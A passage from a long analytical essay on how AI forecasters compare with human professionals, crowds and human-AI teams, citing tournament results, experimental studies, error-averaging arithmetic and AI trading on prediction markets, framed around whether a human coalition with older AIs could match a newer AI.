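| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is estimated from his p-value of 0.935. With scores this variable, Metaculus would need about 600 times as many questions to show that a lead of 0.26 points was real. But the interval is consistent with a true lead of about 6 points for either side, so the teams may not be equally good.

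Compared individually, the professionals look stronger than the bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and in summer professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. These rankings probably overstate their individual skill, because each professional could draw on the others' forecasts and comments, while the bots had no access to the professionals' discussion. Combining bots narrowed the gap. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while a team of ten bots scored −1.25.

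Adding more bots to a team didn't help. Metaculus found that in spring, teams of two to ten bots had similar results and larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A coalition with millions of AIs would gain little by giving each of them a vote, and would need to know which ones forecast well.

FutureEval also gives a rough estimate of how much a newer generation of AI outperforms an older one. If the professionals were equally good in mid-2025 and spring 2026, and the questions were equally hard, the later bot team would beat the earlier one by about 19 points, give or take 9. That means giving the actual outcome about a fifth more probability, which is a large advantage for nine months of progress. But the newer bots didn't beat the professionals, so a team of skilled forecasters with bots nine months old could have matched the newer bots by ignoring its own.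 However, *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the professionals use language models too, so better models may have helped them keep up.

The results also weaken Good Judgment's suggestion that AI forecasters succeed by copying. The bots nearly matched the professionals even though Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from them. The bots could still look up prices for similar questions on prediction markets.

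### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal competition, open to anyone, in which humans and AIs answer about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans came first and second, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. The Hindustan Times reported that AIs took first, second and fifth place in the summer Cup, which ended in September. The questions included the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants could revise their forecasts, and the most points went to those who stayed closest to the truth for longest, which suits a program that checks the news continuously.

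Over 50 questions, a good forecaster could easily beat a better one by luck. In FutureEval's spring season, the leading professional's average over 99 questions had a margin of error of 6.4 points either way, which would be about 9 over 50 questions. If 20 equally good forecasters entered a 50-question contest and their luck was independent, the luckiest would finish almost 9 points above her true level on average. Only 5.7 points separated the highest and lowest averages among the season's ten best bots. The Cup uses a slightly different score, so these figures are only a rough guide to it.

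Midway through the summer, Astral Codex Ten found that only two humans and two AIs from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Preseen-Chestnut, another bot from the spring top ten, had fallen to about 40th. But the winning bot may not have won by luck alone, because in September it was also leading a separate competition among AIs.

The forecasting newsletter Telling the Future compares the Cups to exhibition matches, even though its author works with Preseen. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but by August 2026 he thought they were close. He used to believe forecasting depended on a kind of judgment that people acquire by living in the world, but now he suspects people often use judgment because proper research would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. To answer one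 question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It still made mistakes with probability and couldn't read some web pages.

Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the winning bot, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests that the coalition's members can build excellent forecasters cheaply from commercially available models. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying model. A coalition with good scaffolds could therefore make up most of a year's lead, unless the newer AI had an equally good scaffold, which it could probably build itself if it writes software well.

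### Has AI overtaken the crowd?

The Cup's leading AIs beat hundreds of people forecasting individually, whereas the newer AI would face people who combine their forecasts. The closest existing example of such a group is the Metaculus community, whose members may use AI. Its community forecast is the median of all members' predictions, with more weight on recent ones. In every two-year period since 2016, this forecast has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters.

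The Hindustan Times ranks the winning AIs only against other individual entrants, so the results don't show whether they also beat the community forecast. Indirect evidence suggests that the best AI systems now do. Alexander's scale puts the best AI with a scaffold about 5 points above the community, but he estimated the AI's score by extending the trend for ordinary models to July and adding nine months of progress for the scaffold. FutureEval gives better evidence. A team of bots there came close to the professionals, who score about 10 points above the community on Alexander's scale, so the team probably beats the community, at least on questions like FutureEval's.

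The bots' scores aren't directly comparable with the community's, because each score depends on the quality of the competition. The ten best bots in spring averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points relative to other entrants, and the community forecast averages 14.8 on the main site. Metaculus warns that a good score against bots isn't equivalent to a good score against its human users.

The community is also a poorly organised coalition. In the spring Cup, a simple bot with a standard prompt placed 33rd against 1,130 people, ahead of about 97% of them. It also placed 33rd against only the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so nearly everyone it beat had answered fewer. Metaculus chooses the professionals for their forecasting records, and they discuss their reasoning. A coalition organised the same way might be 10 points better than the crowd without better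 AI or more people. On Alexander's trend, ordinary models improve by about that much in eleven months.

### How well did people see this coming?

Humans assisted by earlier AI systems would have to predict what a newer AI could do, so their record on forecasting AI progress also matters. Forecasters made several predictions about this contest.

| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
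| Nate Silver, 2025: AI matches the best human forecasters in 10–15 years | Rough parity in about a year |
| Tyler Cowen, 2025: in 1–2 years | Rough parity in about a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute's trend, October 2025: parity on ForecastBench in November 2026 | The Institute reported likely parity in July |
| Metaculus' trend, February 2026: ordinary models pass the community by April 2026 | They were still slightly behind in May |
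| Metaculus' trend, February 2026: ordinary models pass the professionals by mid-2027 | Still open |
| Metaculus forecasters: a 15% chance that a bot wins the summer 2026 Cup | A bot won |

Forecasts that extrapolated a trend line were fairly accurate. The Institute's projected date was four months late but well inside its stated range of December 2025 to January 2028. Metaculus' date for AI passing professional forecasters applies to models with a standard prompt, so the close results for bots with elaborate scaffolds don't yet show that it is wrong.

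The 15% forecast scores a poor 0.72 on the Brier scale. That alone proves little, because an event with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. But Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Earlier in 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of hard mathematical problems, that year. Some experts think these errors are a single mistake, since AI abilities tend to rise together and a forecaster who is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about all of them. Good forecasters normally start from how often something happened in the past and adjust a little, and other experts suspect this works badly for something that has never happened and is changing fast.

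Either explanation is bad for the coalition, because its forecasts might be excellent on elections and oil prices but poor on its opponent's abilities. Older AIs might not fix this, since they have made the same mistake. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that instructing an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress raises all its estimates about AI without making it work out what rapid progress would imply.

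### What if, and how long?

Nearly all of these results concern whether something will happen within a few months. A side choosing between plans needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely a strike is if the government cuts fuel subsidies. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote about it, and the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AIs were still behind the top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, though they wouldn't guess how AIs compared with an average intelligent person. The experts were preparing a better test.

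Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell a planner what her plan would cause. Suppose an opposition party wins 80% of elections held in a weak economy and 40% of those held in a strong one, and that the two kinds of economy are equally common. Suppose also that a weak economy stays weak 70% of the time and a strong one turns weak 20% of the time, whoever wins. The chance of a weak economy after an opposition victory is then

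(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 53%

and after an opposition defeat it is about 33%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, yet the election has no effect on the economy.

The remedy is to compare cases that differ in only one respect. Ten yes-or-no background facts produce 1,024 combinations, which are far too many for a human team to forecast one at a time, but an AI could forecast them all at moderate expense. At least one company does something similar, although nobody has studied how well it works. The Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game, to find out. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, play on, and see what the change caused, which is impossible with a real election. If AIs turn out to be good at these comparisons, the coalition's AIs could run them too, but the side with more computing power could run more.

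Long-range forecasts are hard to test because people have to wait for the answers. Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether respiratory infections such as colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement suggests that the AIs reason much as she does, but nobody can score any of these forecasts until 2040. Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and the AIs gave it 1% and 2.2%. He hopes for such a treaty and didn't entirely believe them, partly because the question is so unlike those on which AI forecasters have been shown to do well.

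Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he still expects human judgment to have an edge on forecasts that span years. He doesn't dismiss AI forecasting, since he works with Mantic's AI and treats it as another professional on his team. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test his prediction.

Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If a newer AI had a similar advantage, it might identify an opportunity or a threat months before its opponents did, though a four-month tournament would show little of that advantage.

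### Has the 2025 prediction failed?

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim hasn't failed as worded, because AI has only matched the best human forecasters, as one would expect if both had reached the same limit. Their best support comes from FutureEval, where the professionals worked as a team with some help from AI and finished slightly ahead in both 2026 seasons. An AI's victory in the Cup is weaker evidence, because the entrants compete as individuals and aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

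However, none of these contests tests geopolitical forecasting by itself. FutureEval mixes it with subjects such as aircraft deliveries and global temperatures. In spring, the bot team trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions, the usual form for questions about wars and elections, and led by 3.5 points on forecasts of quantities. The samples were too small for either difference to mean much. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is closer to the subject of the prediction because it covers political questions, with forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies. But the experts' forecasts cover only six main events, too few to separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

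The reason behind the prediction is also still in doubt. If humans are near the limit, AI should stop improving soon after it matches them. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the bots gained about 19 points on the professionals. At that pace, they would have gained roughly another 8 by summer, but they gained only 1, with a margin of error of about 7. This may be an early sign of a limit. Or the bots may have been unlucky in mid-2025, their worst season, which would make their later progress look faster than it was. The professionals could also have improved by using better AI. A few more seasons should distinguish these explanations.

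The phrase "simple automated tools" is another problem. If the human team may consult the best AI forecaster, it can always submit that AI's forecast and tie, so the prediction could hardly fail. If the team must work without AI, the prediction might fail, but we would learn nothing from that about a team that has AI. The fair rule for a contest with a newer AI would let the humans use last year's systems but not this year's. Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval has such a rule.

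## Does a human add anything to an AI forecaster?

People strengthen the coalition only if they add something its AIs lack. In experiments, people usually forecast better with an AI than without one, but often worse than the AI alone.

### Thirty Kickstarter projects

In a University of Michigan study, adding a person made the best AI less accurate. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and AI models which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They collected the forecasts over three days in autumn 2025, while the projects were still raising money, so nobody could look up the results. Everyone read the same 500-word summaries, written by GPT-5, which left out each project's name and the money it had raised so far.

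The AIs were mostly 2025 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on paper, without AI, while being filmed.

The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between the predicted and actual order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

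| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual order |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, averaged | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| Three best models, averaged | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor, averaged | 0.67 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |

Given two projects, Gemini picked the one that raised more money 79% of the time, compared with 67% for the best investor. With only 30 projects, even that gap had a p-value of 0.063, so the smaller drop from 0.74 to 0.67 could easily be luck.

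There is also a simple explanation for the drop. If two forecasters' scores have correlations a and b with the outcome, and c with each other, their equally weighted average has a correlation of

(a + b) / √(2 + 2c)

with the outcome. The formula is only approximate for rankings, but it implies that c was about 0.58 for Gemini and the best investor. Had c been 0.2, the average would have reached about 0.77, and the investor would have improved the forecast despite being much worse than Gemini. So the investor's weakness mattered less than how much the two agreed.

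The managers' pooled ranking was poor, even though each project's position drew on about 70 judgments. But the managers were good at spotting the biggest successes. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, about the same as the best AIs' picks and well above the best investor's 50%. This measure depends heavily on a few hits, since one project raised about 41% of the true top five's money. Success in a contest decided by a few events might also depend on a few correct picks.

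The study is a hard test for people in some ways. None of them had a record as a superforecaster, and the identical summaries gave them no chance to use their own research or private information. The researchers combined people's forecasts with the AIs' only after they were made, and they note that people and AIs might do better working together.

### When an assistant helps

Earlier trials were more encouraging. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities in November 2023, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea the next month. Some could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which was then weeks old. A control group had an older, much weaker OpenAI model that was instructed not to forecast. People with GPT-4 Turbo made errors 24–28% smaller than the control group's.

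The higher figure came from a version of GPT-4 Turbo told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. It beat the version with good forecasting advice only because of one confusing question about Bitcoin. Without that question, the bad assistant reduced errors by 29% and the good one reduced them by 41%. The researchers suspect that talking through the numbers with a capable model helps even if its advice is flawed. But they didn't score GPT-4 Turbo alone on the same scale, so we can't tell whether people added anything to it. They warned that any human contribution might be temporary, as it was in chess.

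Two reviews of many experiments include that comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed more than 100 experiments, mostly with AI that predates modern chatbots. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

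Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes today's language models. AI agents did most of the work, searching for studies and extracting results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Results varied greatly between experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, though the division may not have caused the improvement.

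Beating the better of the human and the AI is a demanding standard for a combined forecast, because nobody may know beforehand which is better. A coalition that can't tell whether to trust its people or its AIs on a new kind of question might sensibly combine their forecasts, even if the result is slightly worse than the better forecast alone. But as AIs improve, people will be the better forecasters on fewer questions, and those are the questions where combining has helped.

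### Nine people who beat their AIs

Averages can hide large differences between people. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a small pilot with questions that resolved on the prediction market Polymarket between November 2025 and January 2026. Some participants had no AI, and others could use one of four models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025. Ming also collected forecasts from the four models alone and afterwards grouped the AI users by how they had worked.

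| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| AI users who mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| AI users who used it to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| AI users who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| GPT-4o alone, and Gemini 3 Pro alone | – | 0.046 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

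The 42 AI users averaged 0.136, barely better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. The nine who reasoned back and forth with the AI did slightly better than every model. They focused on what might upset the expected outcome and left the data to the AI, a division of labour like the one Vaccaro and colleagues found helpful. They scored higher than the other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives. Cognitive ability didn't predict accuracy among AI users.

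Nine people answering ten questions each provide weak evidence, especially since Ming grouped them afterwards. But the result suggests that a coalition should choose which members work with its AIs, and that giving everyone an AI might achieve little.

### Mixing AI forecasts with market prices

Another way to test whether people's and AIs' forecasts draw on different information is to mix an AI's forecast with a prediction market's price. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) did this with an AI system, when the best ready-made model they tried was OpenAI's o3. On 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology, the AI had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market 0.111. A mixture that gave the AI about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone. On an easier set of questions, the AI alone scored 0.075, and adding the market price made the score slightly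 worse.

*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also reports a gain from mixing AI and market forecasts, in markets about which words executives would use when presenting company results. But the benchmark *ForecastGym* (November 2026) found no gain. The market alone scored 0.176 (lower is better), and the average of four models scored 0.219. A mixture with 80% of the weight on the market scored 0.179, and an equal mixture scored 0.189.

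A simple rule explains these different results. Let M be the better forecaster's average squared error, A the other's, and C the average product of their errors on the same question. If the weaker forecaster gets weight w, the mixture's average squared error is

(1 − w)²M + 2w(1 − w)C + w²A

For a small w, this differs from M by about 2w(C − M), so the weaker forecaster helps only if C is less than M. In *ForecastGym*, the scores imply that C was about 0.181, above the market's 0.176, so giving the models any weight would not have helped. In the harder test by Alur and colleagues, C was about 0.097, below the market's 0.111. A human can therefore improve a better AI's forecasts, but only if the human's mistakes are different enough from the AI's.

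### Why numbers help only so far

The same reasoning shows how much a large coalition can gain by averaging. Define a member's error as the gap between her forecast and the true chance, and suppose that errors average out to zero over many questions. Each member's errors have variance v (their average squared size), and any two members' errors have correlation r. We can then split each error into a part that everyone shares, with variance rv, and an individual part, with variance (1 − r)v. Averaging N forecasts leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by N. The average forecast therefore has error variance

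v(r + (1 − r)/N)

The table shows the coalition's error variance as a fraction of v, the error variance of a single member. If the newer AI's error variance is half of v, the coalition beats it only where the value in the table is below 0.50.

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
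| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Three members are enough to beat the newer AI when the correlation is 0.2. The number needed rises to 7 at a correlation of 0.4 and 52 at 0.49. At 0.6, no number is enough, because the error the members share is larger than the newer AI's total error.

But averaging can reduce the newer AI's lead even when it can't make the coalition win. If v is 0.04, a typical member misses the true chance by 20 percentage points, and the newer AI beats that member by 0.02 on the Brier score. Against a very large coalition with r = 0.6, the lead falls to 0.004. Irreducible uncertainty adds the same amount to both sides' scores, so it doesn't change the lead.

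Under the same formula, five members get 80% of the improvement that an infinite number would, whatever the correlation, so adding more soon helps little. Alur and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they averaged repeated runs of their AI. Its score improved sharply from one run to five and only slightly from five to fifteen. Once a coalition has a few dozen forecasters, it gains more by making their errors less alike than by recruiting more of them.

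### How a shared AI makes errors alike

If many members consult the same older AI, its mistakes become part of everyone's error. Suppose that unaided members' errors have variance 100 and are independent, and that the older AI's error has variance 25. Each member combines her own forecast with the AI's. She does best by giving the AI 80% of the weight, which reduces her error variance to

0.8² × 25 + 0.2² × 100 = 20

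If every member does this, their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and even a huge group's average has a variance of 16. If members instead weight the AI's forecast and their own equally, each member's variance rises to about 31, but the correlation falls to 0.2 and the huge group's variance to about 6. A newer AI with half the older one's variance, 12.5, would beat the first group and lose to the second. The coalition can therefore lose because each member relies on the AI as much as is best for their own accuracy. Real people's errors aren't independent, so relying less on the AI would help less than in this example.

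One remedy is for members to write down their forecasts before consulting the AI, and for the coalition to combine the two afterwards. An experiment with two 2023 models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, gives this some support. The Living Library's *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* reports that the models' accuracy improved by 17–28% when they saw the median human forecast, but that simply averaging human and machine forecasts worked better. It's less clear how much harm shared assistants do in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) warns that careless use of AI advice may undermine the benefits of human diversity, but Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent effect on the accuracy of their participants' median forecasts.

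Combining forecasts from several AIs helps less than one might hope. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from around late 2025 and early 2026, and one they had trained specially for forecasting. They tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among these models on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4.

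Removing Grok 4 hurt this team most because its forecasts were less like the others', although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini hardly mattered, since each could largely replace the other. The best team didn't include Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose forecasts were close to Gemini's even though it came from a different company in a different country. The researchers chose the best team using the same 113 questions on which they scored it, so they probably overstate its advantage.

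Similar forecasts don't prove similar errors, because two perfect forecasters would also agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives more direct evidence, though about legal questions with known answers. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, but at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. The coalition may likewise have a member who is right but not know which member it is.

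Averaging also cannot supply information that none of the forecasters has. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average forecast of several language models had an error score of 0.266 on 208 questions, worse than answering 50% every time. The market price in August 2025, when the most recent model's training data ended, had about half that error.

People could help most by contributing private information. A port worker may know that a fleet has cancelled its fuel deliveries, or an official that a minister is about to resign. If neither fact is public, the newer AI may have to guess. But averaging the members' forecasts makes poor use of such knowledge. If 999 members give an event a 10% chance and one with inside information gives it 99%, the average rises only to 10.1%. The informed member has to tell the others what she knows, and they have to believe her. The coalition would also have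 to keep the newer AI from reading the message.

Using different methods can also help. One group might start from how often similar events have happened, another from the interests of the people involved, and a third from a computer simulation. But if all three give the work to the same model, they may repeat its mistakes.

### The missing comparison

Most of these experiments compare people with and without an AI, or a person and an AI together with the same AI alone. Both designs leave out the newer AI's main advantage, which is the gap between generations. None of the experiments compares people using last year's model with this year's model alone on the same questions.

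The closest result is from a side experiment in Ming's pilot. Thirty people used the weakest kind of model in the study, which Ming had altered to ask questions instead of giving answers. The nine or so who reasoned back and forth with it scored 0.042, slightly better than the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro alone, which scored 0.046. Those who would probably have copied an answer, had the model given one, scored 0.149, no better than people without AI. Ming picked out the successful users afterwards, so this shows only that a good human might make up for a weaker model. Her main experiment could have given a fuller answer, but she doesn't report the AI users' scores separately for each model.

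A proper test would score three forecasters on the same new questions: the older AI alone, a team of people with the older AI, and the newer AI alone. Both AIs would need equally good scaffolds and the same deadline. The difference between the team's score and the older AI's would measure what people add, and the difference between the two AIs' scores would measure what the new generation adds. The team would outscore the newer AI if people added more than the new generation did.

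A test of about 100 questions could probably show whether human help lets an older AI close most of the gap with one a year newer. Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions, and its margin of error was far smaller than the apparent gain from nine months of AI progress.

The test would need more than one pair of models, however, because a newer model isn't necessarily better at every kind of forecast. In Michigan, Anthropic's models ranked near the bottom of the AIs despite high scores on most common benchmarks, and the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 beat the largest. The test should also include questions on which people have private information, since AIs still sometimes miss connections that other forecasters make, according to the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future. In the newsletter's view, the remaining question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still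 need.

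## Prediction markets: what a small forecasting edge earns

A prediction market's price is a working example of a coalition's aggregate forecast. On Kalshi, a large American exchange, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. Anyone, including people who use AI, can profit by correcting a wrong price. According to Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, Kalshi has encouraged professional trading firms such as Susquehanna to take part. Fortune (2026) reported a study in which the average error of Kalshi's forecasts was 40% smaller than that of consensus forecasts between February 2023 and mid-2025.

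A better forecaster could still profit from these prices. Before one Federal Reserve decision, Semafor found that traders on Kalshi and on CME, a large futures exchange, differed by as much as 10 percentage points on the chance that interest rates would stay the same. If the newer AI knows something the price doesn't reflect, its trading profits measure the value of that knowledge.

### From $35 to $1.94 million

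In July 2026, Theo Summer, a co-founder of the start-up Preseen, told Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The Hindustan Times later gave the figure as $1.94 million and called it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Preseen's bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup.

It isn't clear how much of this the AI did. Hürriyet Daily News writes that Summer "used AI tools". Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, credits Summer himself and says Summer made the money before Preseen was a company. Agarwal led an investment in Preseen, so he has an interest in the story. None of these accounts includes an audit or a list of trades.

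At fair odds, betting doesn't change a gambler's average wealth, so his chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million by luck can't exceed 35/1,940,000, or about 1 in 55,000, whatever system he uses. If a million people tried, up to about 18 of them could succeed by luck alone, and newspapers would write about them. Preseen's results elsewhere are better evidence of skill. Agarwal reports that its bot finished first of 164 in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, and it later beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest about finance.

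The other, more modest claim concerns FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. In September, the Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a Kalshi portfolio that began at $100,000. The money may not have been real, because FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio from February 2026 and says the company placed no real trades. It also says that a return of 30% a year, about 2.2% a month, would be remarkable. A 6% gain in roughly three months is close to that pace, but three months is a short test. Alexander also met a founder who said his company was beating the stock market by 25%, though Alexander noted that this could be luck.

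### Why good forecasters can lose money

Other AIs have done badly. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. Each lost between 16% and 31% of its money. On Polymarket, where the models could search for their own markets, they lost only 1.1% on average over four weeks, though one never traded. Models that did more research didn't earn more, but those whose first bet on a market was usually right tended to do better. These models had little scaffolding and were several generations old by December 2026, so the best current systems might do much better.

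Accuracy doesn't guarantee profit. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) observe in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that on the largest exchanges, informed forecasters routinely lose money while uninformed traders can profit by following simple rules. They prove that accuracy and profit go together if the forecaster bets in a suitable way.

One simple betting rule shows how the two are related. Suppose the price is m and the forecaster's probability is f. She buys f − m contracts, or bets against the event if f is lower than m. If the outcome o is 1 or 0, her profit in dollars is

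(f − m)(o − m)

Averaged over many questions, this equals M − C, where M is the price's average squared error and C is the average product of her errors and the price's. She therefore profits if C is less than M, which is also the condition for her forecasts to improve the price when mixed with it. She can profit even if she is less accurate than the market. The AI system that Alur and colleagues tested was less accurate than the market on their harder questions, yet this rule would have earned it 1.4 cents per question before costs. In *ForecastGym*, the same rule would have lost half a cent.

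So a profitable AI has information or reasoning that the price doesn't reflect, but it may still forecast worse than the market overall. This helps explain how bots that only tie with the best humans could make large profits. Alexander's main explanation is that AIs are faster and more diligent. A person might need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to study it, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

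A trader also has to decide how much to stake. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI's old forecasts to replay its Polymarket bets under different rules. Staking $10 on each of 58 bets lost 10.7%. Staking the same total in proportion to the AI's disagreement with the price lost 55.5%, because some of its largest disagreements were its worst mistakes. The full system, which rejected doubtful bets and limited its stakes, gained 15.9% on 42 bets, but a profit from so few bets is weak evidence that it would keep making money. The AI's Brier score on all the resolved bets was 0.329, worse than always answering 50%.

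### Costs, thin markets and rivals

Every trade costs money, through both the gap between the buying and selling prices and exchange fees. Zhang and colleagues found that this gap was often 2–5 cents, so a trader who buys at 50 cents may be able to sell immediately for only 48. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed old Kalshi data and found that fees and losing bets could make naive trading unprofitable.

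A trader with a good forecast also needs someone willing to bet against it. In February, FutureSearch's AI studied 153 Kalshi markets and found 24 that looked worth a bet. The company tried to put $4,167 into each, but at acceptable prices it could have invested only about half of its $100,000. The AI's forecast differed most from the market price on whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month. The AI put the probability at 45% and the market price implied 6%, but only $60 worth of contracts were available. The market may also have been right, since the month had two days left.

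Larger bets move the price against the buyer, who takes the cheapest offers first and then has to pay more. Alexander says a human bettor can typically put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A newer AI might find hundreds of small errors in the coalition's forecasts and still be unable to make much money from any one of them.

Some traders also know things that the AI can't find out. FutureSearch avoids markets where insiders probably know the answer, which seems sensible. Fortune reports that in January 2026 an anonymous trader made $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on the fall of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, which raised suspicions of insider trading. FutureSearch also leaves sport and cryptocurrencies to specialists. That excludes most of Kalshi's business, since sport alone made up 81% of the exchange's monthly volume, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic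 Monday*.

Profits also attract competitors. Alexander asked Summer whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, which would have made him more than $100 billion. Summer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. His co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI forecasters would soon dominate these markets. If they did, prices would include the forecasts of last year's AIs, and a newer AI could profit only by forecasting better than they did.

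### What is a 54% forecast worth?

Alexander's lowest anchor for the best possible forecaster, based on the gains from markets in sport and film, sounds unimpressive. If a market dominated by very good human forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, he estimates in Astral Codex Ten that an AI at this anchor would give it 54% on average. At the two higher anchors, it would give 56% and 62%.

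However, an average of 54% doesn't mean that the AI says 54% every time. Suppose it is calibrated and half of such events happen. Its forecasts then average 50% over all the events, and let v be their variance. A calibrated forecaster's high forecasts come true more often than her low ones, so her average forecast on the events that happen is

(0.5² + v) / 0.5

For this to equal 0.54, v must be 0.02. The standard deviation is the square root of v, about 0.14, so the AI's forecast is typically 36% or 64%. Its Brier score is 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25.

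If the AI says 64% and the contract costs 50 cents, how much should it bet? In 1956, the mathematician John Kelly worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a contract with price q and a true chance p, the fraction of capital to stake is

(p − q) / (1 − q)

In this case it is 0.14/0.5, or 28%. A win multiplies the AI's capital by 1.28 and a loss multiplies it by 0.72, so the typical growth per bet, measured in natural logarithms, is

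0.64 × ln 1.28 + 0.36 × ln 0.72 ≈ 0.040

Dividing ln 2 by this number shows that the AI's capital typically doubles in about 17 independent bets. A forecast of 36% is worth just as much, because the AI can bet against the event. The table repeats the calculation for all three anchors, ignoring costs.

| Average forecast when the event happens | Typical forecast | Kelly stake | Bets needed to double | Chance of losing each bet |
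|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 64% | 28% | 17 | 36% |
| 56% | 67% | 35% | 11 | 33% |
| 62% | 74% | 49% | 6 | 26% |

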